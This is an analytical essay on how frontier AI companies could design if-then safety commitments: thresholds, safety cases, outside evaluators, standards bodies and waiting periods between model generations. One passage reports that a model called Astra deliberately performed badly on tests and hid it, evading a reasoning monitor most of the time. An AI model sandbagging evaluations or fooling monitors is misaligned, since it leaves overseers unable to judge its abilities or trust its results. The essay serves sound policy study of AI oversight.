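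Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its rivals' carelessness as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. In April 2026 he promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Its November pause on general releases is a partial test of that prediction. The company paused while it was preparing to sell shares, but it planned a delay of only about six weeks and could keep developing new models.

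## How could an if-then commitment survive changes in models and tests?

A lasting commitment has to let a company correct a bad threshold without letting it drop a good one that has become expensive. Some designs change what triggers the safeguards. Others change who decides, how a company may revise its rules, or how fast it may develop models. A policy can combine several of these designs.

### Safeguards unless danger is ruled out

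In the simplest design, stronger safeguards apply to every new model unless the developer can show that the model is safely below the threshold. When a test saturates, the developer can no longer show this, so the safeguards take effect.

This design has the best record so far. Anthropic used it to put ASL-3 safeguards in place eleven months before it judged that a model had probably crossed its threshold for known biological weapons. Much of the burden fell on scientists whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Anthropic later reduced that burden by adjusting the classifiers, without having to determine what the model could do.

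The rule is harder to keep at the next capability level. Once the tests have saturated, a company can't show that a strong model is below the threshold, so it must apply the safeguards to every new frontier model. That works if the safeguards exist. Otherwise, the company must halt because of uncertainty alone, which gives it a strong reason to abandon the rule. Anthropic's policy combined this rule with a promise to pause, but the company gave up both in February 2026.

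A developer could make the default easier to keep by adding intermediate steps. If it could not rule out a danger, it would immediately take a manageable step, such as tightening limits on who may use the model internally, and would halt only if stronger evidence arrived. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it restricted work with Astra before deciding whether the model was Critical.

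### Starting from tolerable harm

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk of harm is acceptable. For example, it could limit how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals will cause a given amount of economic damage. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is tolerable.

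For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a regulator lets a model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. Analysts estimate that 50 groups a year try to make a suitable weapon, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. Dividing the limit by 50 gives 0.002 percentage points per group, so the model may raise each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.012%. The capability threshold is therefore an uplift of 1.2 times.

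Suppose that safeguards keep 90% of these groups from getting the model's help. The model could then add 0.02 percentage points to the remaining groups' chances, ten times as much as before, without exceeding the tolerable risk. This raises the threshold to an uplift of 3 times. The table shows how the threshold changes when other facts change and the tolerable risk stays the same.

| Situation | Threshold without safeguards | Threshold if safeguards stop 90% of groups |
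|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| Controls on DNA sales halve every group's chance of success | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Only 5 groups a year try | 3 times | 21 times |

This design helps when the threat behind a threshold changes, because the developer can recalculate the capability level. It also makes redefinitions easier to judge, since a company that raises its threshold has to show which estimate changed.

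The weakness is that the estimates can be wrong. If analysts misjudge the number of groups by a factor of ten, the threshold without safeguards moves from 1.2 to 3, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake. Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of the risk from new biological weapons ran from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would have fallen inside that range, so the company could have argued that the risk was above or below it. Google DeepMind already defines its misuse thresholds by expected harm but has not published a number that would settle such an argument.

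Publishing a number is also uncomfortable because someone has to state what probability of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable. A company has little standing to decide that for the people who would be killed.

### Arguments in place of pass marks

A developer can replace a fixed test with a safety case, which breaks the claim that a model is safe enough into smaller claims with evidence for each. For example, the developer might argue that a model can help with cyberattacks, but that classifiers stop nearly all harmful requests and staff would quickly notice the rest. If one test saturates, the developer can replace that evidence and keep the rest of the argument.

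Outsiders can find mistakes in a written argument that they could not find in a score. METR did so when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. This design was limited, however, because Anthropic did not need METR to accept its argument before using the model.

Safety cases also take a lot of expert time, and a new model can undermine an old case. A developer could state in advance which findings would invalidate its case, which would make the case harder to apply where it no longer holds. These findings might include a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests or a monitor that misses more than a set share of planted attacks.

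In OpenAI's work on Astra, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases in which Astra deliberately did badly on a test and hid it. If OpenAI had argued that Astra was safe because its scores were low, and had relied on that monitor to show that Astra wasn't doing badly on purpose, this result should have defeated the argument. The company would then have needed better evidence or stronger safeguards, whatever Astra's true ability was.

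### Triggers from the real world

Developers can also base a trigger for safeguards on what happens outside a test, such as a security incident, a certain kind of use by customers or staff, or a measured rise in the speed of research. These triggers don't saturate, because they have no maximum score.

This design suits cyberattacks fairly well because they are common and many are small, so a minor incident can give warning of a major one. OpenAI attributed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in may have slowed training more than the Critical threshold did.

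In biology, the first clear incident could be the catastrophe. A company could count suspicious requests instead, but better detection would raise the count even if the danger stayed the same.

Triggers based on the rate of progress can also come late, and METR's wide range for Anthropic showed how hard that rate is to measure. Real-world triggers are therefore most useful as a backstop to earlier triggers.

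### Letting someone else decide

An outside body could decide whether a model has reached a threshold. This would stop a company from settling every unclear result in its own favor, but it would not fix a saturated test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access as a first step in September. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training behind them. The essay compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

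Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organizations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organizations would help create them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has since set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

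METR's autumn study of Anthropic is the best evidence on what such access can achieve. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves. METR gave the public a separate estimate and criticized Anthropic's wording. But Anthropic still decided what METR could publish from the company's private data and whether the company had met its threshold.

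*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to refuse an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

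METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which answers part of the concern about independence. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in November also counts in its favor. The objection about authority is harder to answer because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, does not act for the state, and Anthropic can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes Amodei's proposals for legislation, under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models and could block both their release and further internal training. Under such a law, a company could not proceed with a model just because it interpreted the results differently from the evaluator.

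### A standards body run by the companies

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

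Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

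A fuller report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the proposed AI safety body would clarify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments and set the standards that determine which models need evaluation. Both tasks bear directly on thresholds. The working group had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to the US government's testing center. The group was discussing candidates for scientific adviser, including Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop if-then commitments, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

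Shared thresholds would weaken the argument that a careful company must fall behind, at least among the companies that adopt them. They would also stop one of those companies from quietly redefining a threshold for itself. But the companies could still loosen a threshold together, and then no single company would stand out for doing so.

Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and reviews changes to its rules. The AI companies planned their body without such oversight, and Stan reports that they had not set out its enforcement powers. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. 李 reports a fear that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

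Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A company in the lead may sincerely want common limits, but those limits could also protect its position. A public regulator would have a better claim to set them, though it would need enough technical staff to judge the evidence.

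### Rules for changing the rules

A policy can limit how its owner revises it. For example, it could require a notice period before any change that loosens a commitment, but let stricter rules take effect at once.

A 60-day notice period would have delayed Anthropic's insider amendment of May 14, 2025, until July 13. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, so it would have had to meet the old standard, openly make an exception, or delay the model by about seven weeks. California's law has no such effect because it allows notice after the change.

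With each revision, a company could also publish the old and new wording and its rating of every current model under both. Anthropic already publishes the wording and its reasons for changing it. Ratings under both versions would have shown whether the May 2026 change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons moved any model from above the threshold to below it. Of all the designs, this one probably takes the least extra work, because the company must assess its models under the new wording anyway.

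Thresholds could also have an expiry date, by which the company must renew them with new evidence. A stricter rule would have to apply if the company missed the date, because otherwise the commitment would lapse. For example, the company might not be allowed to train a more capable model until it had renewed the threshold.

OpenAI promised a yearly review but still did not specify its Critical safeguards in time. An expiry date in April 2026 with a real consequence would have forced the company to write them before the first warning about Astra. Anthropic has set itself a weaker deadline. It will publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has not.

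The strictest option is to bar a company from loosening a threshold after a model reaches the early-warning level, until the company has judged that model under the existing wording. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have dropped its lower AI research threshold in February 2026 until it had given a clear answer on whether Opus 4.6, and any model close behind, had reached it.

A bar could also lock in a mistake. The company could avoid this by having an outside reviewer approve urgent corrections. Karnofsky's warning applies too, because a company that finds it hard to loosen its rules may choose weak ones at the start. The company could partly address this by starting with a modest threshold it is confident it can keep, and tightening it later.

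There is little direct evidence about any of these rules, because none of the three leading companies appears to have adopted them as a set. In California, a company could make the rules enforceable by writing them into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

### Limits on speed

Amodei's November proposals include a way to slow development even if nobody can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people intervening or understanding how they do it.

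In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the central proposal, which would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh notes that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

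To see how much this could matter, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and cannot start on the next until it can use the latest one for research.

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Pace compared with no wait | Total delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 90% | 84 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 67% | 360 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 57% | 540 days |

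The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Using the same calculation, Häggström finds that a 14-day wait for each of six generations would add three months, which he considers far too little. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

In the November essay, Amodei had already rejected stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Anthropic adopted a long wait, it alone would be delayed, which explains why it chose a much shorter one than it wants the law to require. The 14-day rule therefore does little to show whether a company could tolerate 60 or 90 days.

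Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next generation of models by moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Unlike the pause on general releases, this delay slows development.

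Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic still decides when it is ready to start.

A waiting period is much easier to enforce than a limit on the measured pace of research, because an inspector only has to count days. It also gives slow tests more time to produce results before the next model arrives. But someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the waiting period by making many small improvements that each fall short of that standard, unless the law compared every model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

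Someone must also judge which work qualifies for the safety exemption. A method that makes models better at following instructions can improve both their safety and their capabilities. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could describe much of its research as alignment work.

Amodei's last principle would bring if-then commitments into law. According to Parekh, it would set capability thresholds at which companies could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security. Those thresholds would have the same problems with tests and definitions as the ones companies set themselves.

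### Would any of this have changed the three cases?

The table applies each design to what happened in biology, cyberattack and AI research. It assumes that the company kept to the rule.

| Design | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unless danger is ruled out | Already worked for known weapons; could have required state-level security once new weapons were in doubt | Could have turned the August 7 warning into a halt | Could have applied by February 2026 |
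| Tolerable risk | Estimates too uncertain to decide | Would have needed an estimate of likely attacks | No agreed way to turn research speed into harm |
| Safety case | Clearer evidence, probably the same safeguards | Clearer grounds for release | Gaps in the evidence easier to see |
| Real-world triggers | Too late | Probably caused part of the slowdown | Late and hard to measure |
| Outside decision | A more independent answer on new weapons | A date for the Critical finding that OpenAI did not choose | Possibly an earlier finding, with little effect |
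| Revision rules | Insider amendment delayed | Critical safeguards written sooner | Lower threshold kept for longer |
| Speed limit | More time for laboratory studies | More time to prepare, if the wait slowed Astra | A direct limit on using new models for research |

For known biological weapons, Anthropic's existing rule achieved most of what a better design could have. But for new ones, the recommended protection would probably require security that Anthropic had not built. Better evidence could have made that gap clearer, but only a halt or earlier investment in security would have closed it.

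In the cyber case, OpenAI had a threshold it could apply but no written plan for what to do when a model reached it. An expiry date might have made the most difference, by forcing the company to decide on safeguards before it had a model to release. An outside evaluator could have judged whether Astra was Critical, but it would also have had no written rule for what OpenAI had to do next.

A better way of deciding whether a company had crossed a threshold would have made the least difference for AI research. Even if METR had ruled in August that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, the policy would still have called mainly for research, monitoring and reporting. A waiting period would have directly limited how Anthropic used its new models, and an outside decision could then have helped to enforce it.

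### Who interprets the rule?

The strongest objection to all these designs is that the people who interpret them still have discretion. Someone has to decide what counts as ruling out a danger, which estimates of harm are credible, and whether a revision loosens a rule or only clarifies it. A company under pressure to release a model can use that discretion in its own favor, and outside evaluators have relationships and interests that could affect their judgment too.

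One reply is that it matters who has the discretion, because an evaluator with no shares in a company gains less from a release than the company does. But an evaluator that depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticize it, so outside evaluation works best when someone other than the company controls both the evaluator's funding and its access.

Before it trains a model, a company can also publish examples of test results and say how it would classify them. OpenAI could have explained in 2025 how many and what kinds of well-protected systems a model had to break into to count as Critical. It could still have changed its mind in 2026, but the public could have seen the change. Examples will not cover every case, and a new test may produce results that nobody imagined.

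Some consequences can also depend on facts that need little interpretation, such as whether a deadline has passed or a required document exists. These facts are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they are more useful for preventing delay, since a company cannot easily argue that an unwritten safeguard plan is finished.

Courts are another interpreter that companies do not choose. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety because companies' incentives do not match the public's. A court usually acts after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

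Some discretion is also valuable. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in ineffective rules while waiting can leave society exposed. Anthropic used its discretion well when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview even though no cyber threshold required it to. A commitment can allow for such decisions by setting a minimum and leaving the company free to be more careful.
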